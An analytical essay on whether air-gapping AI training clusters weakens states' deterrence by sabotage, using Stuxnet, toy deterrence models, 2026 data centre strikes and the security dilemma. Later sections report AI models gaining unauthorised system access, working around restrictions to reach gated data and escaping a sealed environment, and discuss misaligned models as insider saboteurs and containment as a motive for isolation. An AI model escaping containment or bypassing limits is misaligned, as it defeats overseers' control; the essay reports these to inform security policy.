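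A saboteur attacking an air-gapped cluster also gets little feedback. The attackers at Natanz had an unusual advantage, since IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges and reported the numbers every quarter. No equivalent body counts the failed chips in an AI cluster or reports how a training run is going. A rival would have to rely on spies, or wait for the developer to release a model and try to judge whether it was worse than it should have been. Without feedback, the rival can't tell whether to stop, try again or use force.

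Isolation also makes sabotage hard to time, because the attacker can't send commands to malware already inside the cluster. Stuxnet ran on its own schedule, repeating its attack about once a month, which suited a long campaign against a plant that ran continuously. A state that wants to stop an AI project only when it becomes dangerous needs to choose the moment. It could plant malware that acts on a fixed date or when the cluster meets some condition, but it would have to predict the project's progress well in advance.

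The saboteur also can't easily call off the attack. Langner found that Stuxnet's creators had no technical means of disabling it once it was on the plant's equipment. They could monitor and update infected computers that had an internet connection until August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked access to their servers. By then contractors had unintentionally spread Stuxnet beyond Natanz, and it eventually infected around 100,000 computers worldwide. This lack of control would be a serious problem for a state that wants to limit its sabotage and stop if the other side backs down.

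Other cases suggest that attackers often have little control over malware once it is inside an isolated network. The security company ESET (2021) surveyed all 17 publicly known sets of malware built to cross air gaps and found that every one used USB drives. About half could only send information out, so the attackers could not update the malware or give it new commands. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands, such as copying certain kinds of files. Some required a person on site to carry the drive and run the program.

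All 17 pieces of malware in ESET's survey were built for spying, and ESET found sabotage functions in at least one. Even Stuxnet collected information, as SecurityWeek notes in its report on the survey. The survey can't establish that states rarely try to sabotage isolated networks, because ESET counted only malware that communicates covertly with its creators across the gap. This definition excludes tampered components and programs that enter, cause damage and never report back. ESET could also include only cases that somebody had discovered and published.

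The survey is better evidence about the difficulty of theft. These attackers were taking documents and other small files, which fit on a few USB drives. The cases don't show that anyone could move terabytes of weights out of a guarded cluster this way. All 17 cases also involved attacks on Windows computers, and AI clusters generally don't use Windows.

In a theory included in Aanonsen's review, the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so improving one tends to weaken the others. This helps explain why an air gap is such an obstacle to sabotage, since it makes all three harder to achieve at once. A saboteur who prepares patiently may do more damage but can miss the chance to stop a fast-moving project, while one who acts quickly will know less about the target and have less control over the result.

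Jason Healey, another scholar, replies that cyber operations can hit many systems at once and have a large cumulative effect when attackers repeat them. He also thinks states have held back so far because the stakes were too low. A breakout would raise the stakes, but his argument about repetition applies much better to a connected cluster, because an air gap makes repeated attacks difficult.

Isolation also causes problems for the defenders. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their software sends from customers' computers. Isolated computers send no such reports, and ESET found that several of the 17 sets of malware had operated for years before anyone exposed them. The staff of an air-gapped cluster have to do more of the work of detecting malware themselves, and a supplier's engineer can't log in remotely to fix the problems they find.

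### Checkpoints and recovery

A developer can't retrieve stolen weights from a rival, but can usually repair the effects of sabotage. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training so that they can resume after a crash without starting again.

If a saboteur crashes the cluster on day 60 of a 100-day training run with hourly checkpoints, the developer loses at most an hour of training, plus the time needed for repairs. If the saboteur instead starts quietly corrupting the model on day 20 and the developer finds out on day 60, the developer has to go back to day 20 and loses 40 days. If nobody notices until the end, the loss is 80 days. The delay depends mainly on how quickly the developer detects the interference, so the most damaging sabotage would be hard to notice.

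Abecassis uses this to argue against MAIM in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours stopping the development of advanced AI at a much earlier stage. He argues that developers track a model's performance so closely during training that they would plausibly notice interference long before the end. They could then return to the last good version, even if they had missed the damage at first. He concludes that sabotage at best sets the project back.

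In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training is noisy enough to hide many cyberattacks, but they also cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its score on standard tests. If results are that predictable, a model that scored much lower than its computing power suggested would attract attention.

Each argument may be right about a different kind of damage. Sabotage that badly weakens the whole model should show up in the training measurements, but sabotage of one specific ability could be much harder to spot, because developers can't predict specific abilities well. Abecassis himself notes that developers have been unable to forecast how good their next model would be at finding software vulnerabilities. A saboteur might therefore be able to weaken the ability that most worried the rival without affecting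 the overall scores. Doing so would require detailed knowledge of the training process, and without feedback the saboteur couldn't know whether it had worked.

If the corrupted data is still in the training set, or the harmful code is still in the software, training resumed from a checkpoint will go wrong in the same way. The developer has to find the cause first, which could take longer than repeating the lost training. Checkpoints also don't help if researchers who don't suspect sabotage abandon a good idea because it seemed to fail, much as the managers at Natanz blamed their own people.

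Backups also create a conflict between the two kinds of protection. A saboteur may try to damage the checkpoints as well as the running model. Keeping several copies in different places guards against this, but guarding against theft means keeping as few copies as possible.

Hardware takes longer to replace than software. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He expects an attack on AI hardware to fall short too, because the chips may be of different types, in different places, and controlled by different organisations. Defenders could also switch off the power before the damage spread. This argument is more persuasive for a country's whole AI industry than for one air-gapped cluster, which may contain many identical chips in a single building. The SL5 draft requires every weight enclave to stay within one facility, so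 isolation can make the hardware more concentrated.

Another difference from Natanz is the number of spare machines. Iran had more centrifuges in storage than in operation. An AI developer will keep some spare chips for routine failures, but is unlikely to leave more than half of its most expensive equipment unused. Physical damage to most of a cluster could therefore delay the developer longer than the damage at Natanz delayed Iran, since the developer would have to obtain new chips or move the work to another site.

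The only evidence about full campaigns of AI sabotage comes from tabletop exercises. Abecassis describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He acknowledges that the sample is small. The results also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage. The exercises support the view that delay is more likely than permanent failure, but they can't be used to estimate how long the delay would be.

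### What AI changes

Stuxnet and the malware in ESET's survey all predate AI models that can do much of a hacker's work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that widely available, capable AI hackers would make it easier for terrorists and other rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. The same tools would also help a state sabotage a rival's cluster.

They would also weaken Lindsay's argument that cyber weapons are too complex to give attackers much of an advantage. If models can do much of the skilled work cheaply, weaker states may be able to mount attacks that only the strongest could manage before, and the strongest could attempt many more.

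AI helps a saboteur much less against an air-gapped cluster. An AI agent attacks by running a command, looking at the result and deciding what to do next, often over many attempts. It can't do this across an air gap, however good it is at finding flaws.

AI could still help a saboteur outside the air gap. Contractors, suppliers and chip makers have connected networks, and automated attacks would let a rival try to infect many of them at once. This would partly restore the repeated attempts that the air gap prevents. A saboteur could also use a model to test a harmful file thoroughly on a copy of the cluster's software, making the file more likely to work the first time. But developers can use the same models to look for flaws in their own software before they bring it into the cluster, and they have the advantage of knowing how the cluster is set up.

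A capable AI agent inside the cluster could observe what happened, choose when to act and try again without outside contact. The cluster already contains powerful models, and Thiergart and colleagues regard a compromised or misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend) as a kind of insider that might sabotage research. It isn't known whether a rival could turn a model into a useful saboteur by tampering with its training data. The current SL5 draft contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models, although many of its defences against hostile states would also restrict them.

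## What isolation does to a rival's threat to stop the project

An air gap makes cyber sabotage less likely to work, so it makes the threat of sabotage less persuasive. How much this weakens deterrence depends on what else a rival could threaten, mainly a physical strike.

### A small model of denial

Suppose a state is deciding whether to race for decisive AI capability. Success would be worth G, and the attempt costs K whether it succeeds or not. If q is the chance that a rival stops the project, the state races when

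(1 − q) × G > K

The rival tries cyber sabotage first, which works with probability c. If it fails, the rival orders a physical strike with probability w, and the strike succeeds with probability k. The chance of stopping the project is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − w × k)

The numbers that follow are invented. Let G be 100, K be 30 and k be 0.9. The state then stays out of the race only if it thinks the rival has at least a 70% chance of stopping its project.

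| Chance that cyber sabotage works (c) | Chance of a strike order needed to deter (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.78 |

With a connected cluster and a c of 0.6, the rival has to convince the state that the chance of a strike is a little over one in four. If an air gap cuts c to 0.1, the chance has to be about three in four. A state that thought a strike as likely as not would hold back if its cluster were connected but race if it were air-gapped. Closing the cyber route therefore makes deterrence depend mostly on physical strikes.

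Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same conclusion without a formula in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. They imagine a government that considers firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced model there. The government might make this mistake because the rival has started hiding its work.

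Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, similarly think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An air gap built to the SL5 standard would make both much harder.

The model treats w as fixed, but an air gap might change it. A government that has lost its cyber options may be more willing to strike because it has no alternative. It may also find it harder to make the threat of a strike convincing. The middle rungs of the MAIM ladder let a state show its determination in small steps, and without them it has to go almost directly from spying to missiles. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable balance of sabotage threats requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them. An air gap reduces both,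 since a rival can no longer watch or sabotage the cluster through its network.

### What the threat puts at risk

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that halting an AI project hurts a state about as much as having a rival destroy it, since the state loses the project either way. In the model, a state that races and fails also loses K, but K shrinks as the project advances because the state can't recover money it has already spent. If 20 of the original 30 has been spent, only 10 remains at stake, and deterrence needs a 90% chance of stopping the project. The required w rises to 0.83 for the connected cluster and 0.99 for the air-gapped one. The threat is therefore weakest late in the project, when a laboratory is also most likely to switch on its strongest protections.

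Nuclear deterrence doesn't have this weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two using the smallest prize, V*, that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

I is the cost of the attempt, π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, and D is the damage from retaliation. As D grows, a larger prize is needed to justify striking first. The paper's model of the AI race has no credible second strike, so a larger possible disaster does not deter the racers. MAIM adds a threat that this model leaves out, but the threat is to take away the prize, not to inflict damage on the scale of D.

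If the rival also punished the state, imposing a further loss of 100 whenever it stopped the project, the state would hold back once its chance of being stopped reached 35%, and the w needed against the air-gapped cluster would fall from 0.74 to 0.31. MIRI's Abecassis predicts a shift towards punishment. He argues that states will come to rely on threats against assets unrelated to AI because sabotage can't guarantee failure. He considers such threats much more dangerous than credible denial because they are more likely to escalate. An air gap would add to the pressure to make them.

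### When sabotage only causes delay

So far "stopped" has meant stopped permanently, but sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can return to a checkpoint and replace broken machines. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that the targeted state can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. They conclude that a rival can't threaten sabotage convincingly when it has so little confidence in the result.

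Suppose a successful attack only delays the project, and finishing late still secures a fifth of the original gain. Deterrence then requires an 87.5% chance that the attack succeeds, so w has to be 0.76 for the connected cluster and 0.96 for the air-gapped one. If the late project keeps more than 30% of the gain, no threat of this kind will deter the state, even if the attack is certain to succeed.

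How much a delay matters depends on the size of the lead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A six-month setback would have erased that lead, but a state two years ahead would still be ahead after the same delay. Threatening sabotage is therefore more effective between close competitors, provided the state making the threat isn't suffering similar delays itself.

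Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't have to stop superintelligence permanently. They hope it would delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They also argue that the threat is useful against a state that races anyway. Threatening to sabotage projects that use especially risky methods, such as fully automated AI research, would encourage the state to choose safer ones, and hardening its project against sabotage would take money and effort away from research.

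Their last point means that protection against sabotage increases K. If isolating the cluster raised K from 30 to 50, the w needed would fall from 0.74 to 0.49, so the cost of the air gap would undo much of its benefit to the racing state. But this applies only if the state wouldn't have paid for isolation otherwise. A state that isolates all its valuable models to prevent theft has that expense whether it races or not.

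The model also assumes that governments care only about the average outcome. Abecassis notes that many leaders avoid large risks and might give up a project that would probably lose a huge investment, even if the possible gain seemed to justify it. But he thinks fear of a rival's superintelligence could make them accept risks they would normally refuse.

### A threat that a rival cannot demonstrate

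The state deciding whether to race has to guess the value of c. A rival who wants to deter the state would like the guess to be high, but showing how the attack works would let the state prevent it. The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long have studied this problem as a choice between concealing and revealing a military capability.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that deterrence holds only if each side's readiness to attack the other's projects is common knowledge. Yet many of the cyberattacks they recommend depend on secrecy. They say that spying on most AI companies would take only a zero-day in Slack or the iPhone. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so it loses much of its value once a rival demonstrates it. By contrast, a government can test a missile in public and still use the same type later.

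Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of sabotaging a connected cluster but keeps its methods secret, and the owner puts the chance at 20%. The owner acts on that estimate, so the rival needs a w of 0.69 to deter the owner. An air gap then lowers both the true chance and the estimate to 10%, and the required w rises to 0.74. The air gap removes most of the rival's ability to stop the project by cyber means, but it hardly changes deterrence because the owner already thought the attack was unlikely to succeed.

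In this example, isolation weakens sabotage more as a way to stop a project than as a deterrent. Owners have some reason to guess that a rival's chance of success is low. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that even wars involving the leading cyber powers have seen rather few very damaging cyberattacks. They also expect that a large AI project could use its own models to find and fix flaws, which would shorten the useful life of any attack method a rival revealed.

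A rival can show its skill without explaining a particular attack, by publicising its cyber forces or letting others attribute an old operation like Stuxnet to it. This may persuade the owner of a connected cluster that the threat is credible, because the owner knows that intruders often find a way in. The owner of an air-gapped cluster will want to know how the rival would reach it, and a truthful explanation might expose an engineer or supplier whom the owner could then arrest or replace.

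Some threats still work after the target learns how they would be carried out. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. The target couldn't fix this with a software update, and an air gap wouldn't help. But a cluster that already has its chips could finish a training run before the shortage mattered.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that ambiguity can help deterrence. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid this way. The uncertainty in that example is about when the United States would respond, and nobody doubts that its nuclear weapons work. An owner who doubts that sabotage can work at all has much less reason to be cautious.

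### The comparison with missile defence

Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty rests on the idea that a superpower able to shoot down most retaliatory missiles might be tempted to strike first. Its enemy, fearing this, might strike even earlier. Similarly, a state whose cluster can survive sabotage might be tempted to race, and its rivals might attack before the protection is complete.

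The period when a defence is being built is dangerous. If a rival has a 60% chance of sabotaging a cluster today and expects that to fall to 10% once the air gap is in place, it has a reason to act now, even if the project isn't yet threatening.

Missile defence has one main purpose, but an air gap also protects against theft, which most owners would say is why they want one. The superpowers could give up missile defence without making it easier for terrorists to take their missiles, whereas an AI developer that gives up isolation makes its weights easier to steal.

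Hendrycks and colleagues try to resolve this by aiming for a middle level of security, strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. They don't recommend trying to keep out a superpower. They expect that closing every route of espionage would take years of extreme effort and force laboratories to move staff to an isolated site. Laboratories would also lose many researchers, because a double-digit percentage of those at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think such measures would fail anyway and increase the risk of escalation. In their view, a rival superpower stealing a dangerous model may be a far smaller threat than the model's public release.

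This position asks a government to accept that its main rival may take its most valuable models. Many people in AI security want to prevent that. *AI Security Priorities* reports what more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields considered most important. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets ranked first. A country that adopted such a strategy would be trying to deter attacks that its rivals must be able to threaten for MAIM to work.

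The United States could weaken a rival's threat of cyber sabotage without an air gap. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it commits to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review already raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A defender of MAIM, commenting below their essay, calls the strategy "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. A rival that believed the American threat might not use its cyber weapons even if they would work.

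### Theft as a way to even out capabilities

The same commenter argues that stealing weights is a kind of attack on a rival's project, because it narrows the gap in capabilities between the two states. The commenter mentions that some projects' weights have become harder to steal, and says this is one of the changes states should work to offset.

To add this effect to the model, suppose the rival has an even chance of stealing the finished weights, and that theft reduces the racing state's gain from 100 to 20 by ending its monopoly. The expected gain falls to 60, and a 50% chance of stopping the project is enough to deter the state. The table shows the w needed in each case.

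| | Sabotage likely to work (c = 0.6) | Sabotage unlikely to work (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of theft | 0 | 0.49 |
| No chance of theft | 0.28 | 0.74 |

In the top left cell, the rival doesn't need to threaten a strike. Preventing theft alone raises the required w to 0.28. A network that blocked theft but did nothing to prevent sabotage would therefore weaken the rival's deterrent without eliminating it.

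Wildeford and Delaney also expect theft to even out capabilities, but they use this to question MAIM's starting point. They think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. If so, the United States might never gain enough of a lead to dominate anyone, and China would have less reason to risk a war by attacking data centres. On this view, weak security against theft makes a preventive attack less likely, and a laboratory that achieved SL5 would make one more likely.

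A stolen copy only partly offsets a rival's lead. The thief needs enough chips to run it, and the original developer may soon have something better, especially if AI systems have taken over much of the research. Theft also does nothing to prevent the other danger that motivates MAIM, a state losing control of its own AI. It adds to that danger, because the government that stole the copy could lose control of it too.

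### The 2026 attacks on data centres

If an air gap makes deterrence depend more on physical strikes, it matters whether states can and would carry them out. Until 2026 there was little direct evidence about attacks on large data centres. In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), the attacks disrupted the power supply and triggered fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. In September Amazon said it couldn't restore access to resources and data held only at two of the sites, although most customers had recovered from backups or copies elsewhere.

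ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the technology company Yandex between 8 and 11 October, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. Russia had recently struck data centres in Ukraine, disrupting internet access and television broadcasts. The first Yandex site hit, at Sasovo, housed two of the company's three supercomputers. Most experts predicted that repairs would take months or years.

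These attacks show that data centres are soft targets. They are too large to hide easily and can't be moved, and a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can cause lasting damage. The attackers did not need access to the computers, so an air gap would not have helped. The chips may also be hard to replace. Yandex's supercomputers used Nvidia A100s, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects will be very hard for Russia to obtain again.

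The attacks also show how much depends on the number of sites. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported on the day of the first strike that Yandex had moved its work to other facilities, which were operating normally with some restrictions. Yandex had practised for the loss of one data centre but had not prepared to lose three in four days, and the disruption became much worse. Ukraine limited the damage from Russian attacks by storing critical data in allied countries, while Russian law required companies to keep their data in Russia.

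Stopping a single training run might be easier, because the run may depend on one large cluster. But to prevent the owner from resuming it elsewhere, an attacker would also have to destroy the checkpoints or every other cluster large enough to use them.

This evidence supports a fairly high value for k, the chance in the model that a strike succeeds, if the building is undefended and above ground. Even if every strike worked, the w needed against the air-gapped cluster would fall only from 0.74 to 0.67. Protection against strikes matters more, because if burying the cluster reduced k below about 0.67, no threat to strike would be enough.

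The attacks are much weaker evidence about w, the chance that a government orders a strike. Iran, Ukraine and Russia were already at war and attacking power stations, refineries and other infrastructure, so attacking data centres too was a small step. Ukraine was also retaliating for attacks on its own facilities. A government that ordered a preventive strike on an AI project would be starting a war, possibly between nuclear powers, based on an intelligence estimate of what a model might be able to do later.

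Wartime attackers can also benefit from temporary disruption. Ukraine benefited from every hour that Russians couldn't make payments or use cloud services, whether or not the data centres eventually reopened. A preventive attacker, by contrast, would be risking war to stop one project, and would gain little if the owner could restart it elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which eventually included military strikes. But Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, whereas the United States and China are both nuclear-armed.

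Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, goes further and considers the threat of strikes not credible. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, or trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to prevent the strike. His point about hundreds of targets applies to a country's whole AI industry, but it is less persuasive for one isolated cluster that a rival fears most.

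Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that affect the risk. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates and Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. No one has evidence from an attempt to build superintelligence, so the disagreement rests largely on judgements about how leaders would behave.

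### Resilience and restraint

Some researchers at RAND think stability should come from making AI projects harder to attack, which is the reverse of MAIM. Mazarr proposes that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and build in spare capacity, so that no one can expect a first strike to succeed. He would combine this with formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter military capabilities an adversary might gain from advanced AI. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

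Like MAIM, both proposals draw on the Cold War, but they take a different lesson from it. Mazarr says MAIM inverts the logic that kept the nuclear peace. In his account, that peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, while MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first. He wants states to preserve a similar ability to retaliate in the AI age.

The disagreement is about whether an air-gapped cluster is more like a protected missile or a missile defence system. Protecting missiles made the Cold War safer because their owner could use them to retaliate but not to escape retaliation. Missile defence threatened to let its owner escape. A protected cluster is like the missile if it only keeps a state level with its rivals. But if it could give that state a decisive advantage, it is more like missile defence, and rivals who leave it alone risk being dominated.

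Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which a country gains absolute superiority, which means a small G in the model. If G were 40 instead of 100, a 25% chance of stopping the project would be enough to deter the state, and below 30 it wouldn't race even if nobody threatened it. Frelinger and Mueller's countermeasures would also reduce G, since a lead in AI is worth less against an opponent that can defend itself. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, which makes G very large. At a G of 1,000, the state with the air-gapped cluster would race even if a strike were certain. Resilience is a promising approach if Mazarr is right, but if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, it would protect the project that everyone else most wants to stop.

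Restraint addresses the rival's reasons for attacking. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use advanced AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to. They see two main difficulties. The first is that a state with a lot to lose from breaking a promise today may have little to lose once it has gained overwhelming power. A public commitment, for example, relies on the threat of damage to a country's reputation, which may matter little to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The second is that the people who made the promise may change their minds or leave office.

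They think restraint becomes more feasible if a rival is uncertain whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy its rivals. If a rival government puts each of these at 50%, given the ones before it, it would estimate a 12.5% chance that its survival is threatened. If credible restraint reduced the third figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look like the greater risk. Restraint doesn't require the United States to leave its clusters open to sabotage, so it is compatible with an air gap. But isolation could raise the rival's second and third estimates if the rival takes it as a sign of an approaching breakout.

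## What a rival can infer from an air gap

A rival that sees an air gap has to guess whether the owner fears theft or is planning a breakout. Governments have often had to make similar guesses about each other's forts, navies and missiles, and wrong guesses can lead to a conflict that neither side wants.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978): many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows don't threaten the neighbors, but a navy built to protect a state's shipping can also raid other countries' coasts, and those countries have to prepare for that whatever the state intends.

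Under MAIM, the great powers rely on being able to break into each other's projects. An air gap therefore gives them reason to be alarmed, even though it seems defensive because it can't hurt anyone.

Jervis asked whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also enable it to attack. If they don't, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they build, and they get some warning when a neighbour starts to acquire offensive weapons. He thought a clear difference between defensive and offensive weapons and policies would come close to abolishing the security dilemma.

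Fortifications are his most obvious example of a defensive measure, since they can't occupy anyone's territory, but aggressors build them too. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that the countries of central Europe would change their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer enter. The forts threatened nobody, but they would stop France from interfering while Germany expanded elsewhere. An air gap could similarly help a breakout by stopping rivals from interfering.

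Jervis combined this question with whether attack or defence has the advantage, and arrived at four possible worlds. For AI clusters, attack corresponds to a breakout, and defence to whatever allows other states to avoid domination.

| | A breakout would bring lasting dominance | Rivals could catch up or protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation looks the same whatever its purpose | Doubly dangerous: any air gap may hide a breakout, and waiting to find out may be fatal | Rivals are suspicious but can afford to wait |
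| Isolation for a breakout looks different | Cautious states can isolate without causing alarm, and a breakout is possible but gives some warning | Doubly stable: a breakout gains little and isolation worries nobody |

An air gap alone puts the world in the top row. The column depends on whether a lead in AI can become overwhelming, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, or whether superintelligence will emerge gradually, as Mazarr expects. Governments may also misjudge which column they are in. Jervis thinks the European powers could have been in the doubly stable world before 1914 if they had understood that their military technology favoured defence. They believed it favoured attack and behaved as if they were in the most dangerous world.

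*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers similar problems for AI. In it, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders will act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before very advanced AI arrives, and that a faster but more transparent race might be safer. Air gaps would make the race less transparent, whether it is fast or slow.

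Two other contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware. This might help an observer identify a military cluster, but a breakout could begin in a civilian one.

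### How much an air gap should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. If B means that the project is a breakout and A means that its cluster has an air gap, then

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / [P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival starts with a 20% estimate that a project is a breakout, and thinks that 95% of breakout projects and 80% of merely cautious ones would use an air gap. Out of 100 such projects, 19 of the 20 breakouts and 64 of the 80 cautious projects would be air-gapped. Breakouts would therefore make up 19 of the 83 air-gapped projects, or about 23%, so seeing an air gap would raise the rival's estimate by only about three percentage points.

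| What the rival sees | Chance if breakout | Chance if cautious | Revised estimate of a breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air gap, when most cautious projects use one | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| No air gap, in the same circumstances | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| An air gap, when few cautious projects use one | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Some other measure that mainly breakouts adopt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

When air gaps are common, a connected cluster reassures a rival more than an isolated one alarms it. The third row is closer to current practice, because no leading laboratory has yet reached SL5. The first cautious developer to isolate its cluster may therefore attract a lot of suspicion, and later ones much less. If isolation became standard, rivals would be less likely to misunderstand honest developers, but a breakout would also be easier to hide among them.

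How sure a rival must be before it acts depends on whether it can safely wait. Jervis contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an adversary had made its intentions clear, but Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already have been in grave danger by then. A state a few months behind in AI is more like Britain, while one with few advanced chips and no prospect of catching up is more like Austria. If the second state would attack once its estimate reached 22%, even the small rise from 20% to 23% would lead it to attack.

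### Innocent reasons for isolation

The most obvious innocent reason for an air gap is to prevent theft by a capable state, the threat that led RAND to recommend complete isolation at its highest security level. The Institute for Progress, in a proposal for a national programme to reach SL5, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A developer might then also need an air gap against criminals whom ordinary security could once have kept out.

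Developers may also isolate a cluster because it does classified work, but that would not reassure a rival, who may suspect that the classified work is the breakout. The rival might even suspect this of a private laboratory with no government work. Thiergart and colleagues took their building requirements from the US rules for facilities that handle classified information, so a company that follows the SL5 draft may build something that looks like a secret government site. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

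Developers may also isolate a cluster to contain the AI itself. The SL5 draft lists misaligned models as a threat. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the Task Force wants to buy time for technical alignment work by containing the risk of losing control of AI.

Several incidents in 2026 made this concern more pressing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability.

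In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added less serious cases, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The suspension applied to tests and did not air-gap a training cluster.

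Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. This isn't an air gap, because a default can have exceptions, but it shows that one measure can have several motives. Anthropic wrote that it had to guard against the theft of weights and other secrets, against its own models hacking their way out, and against attackers using AI models to break in. An outside observer who noticed the change in traffic could not have told which of these threats mattered most.

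Containing a model is an innocent reason for an air gap, but it may still worry a rival. A developer has most reason to contain a model that is capable enough to escape, so isolation for this purpose suggests an advanced project. MAIM is also meant to prevent a state from losing control of its AI, which could happen by accident even to a careful developer. The 23% in the example is only the chance of a deliberate breakout, so a rival who feared either danger might learn more from the air gap than that figure reflects.

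### When isolation would be stronger evidence

States pay special attention to actions that a peaceful state would have no reason to take. In Jervis's example, a new transport link alarms other countries more if it has no commercial value. An air gap usually has an innocent use, but the way a developer introduces it may be harder to explain as innocent.

Isolating a single site would be suspicious if the developer left copies of equally capable models on connected machines elsewhere. A thief could take one of those instead, so protection against theft would be a poor explanation for the isolation. But the SL5 draft protects only models above a capability threshold that the developer chooses, so a developer guarding against theft might isolate one site because it holds the only model above that threshold.

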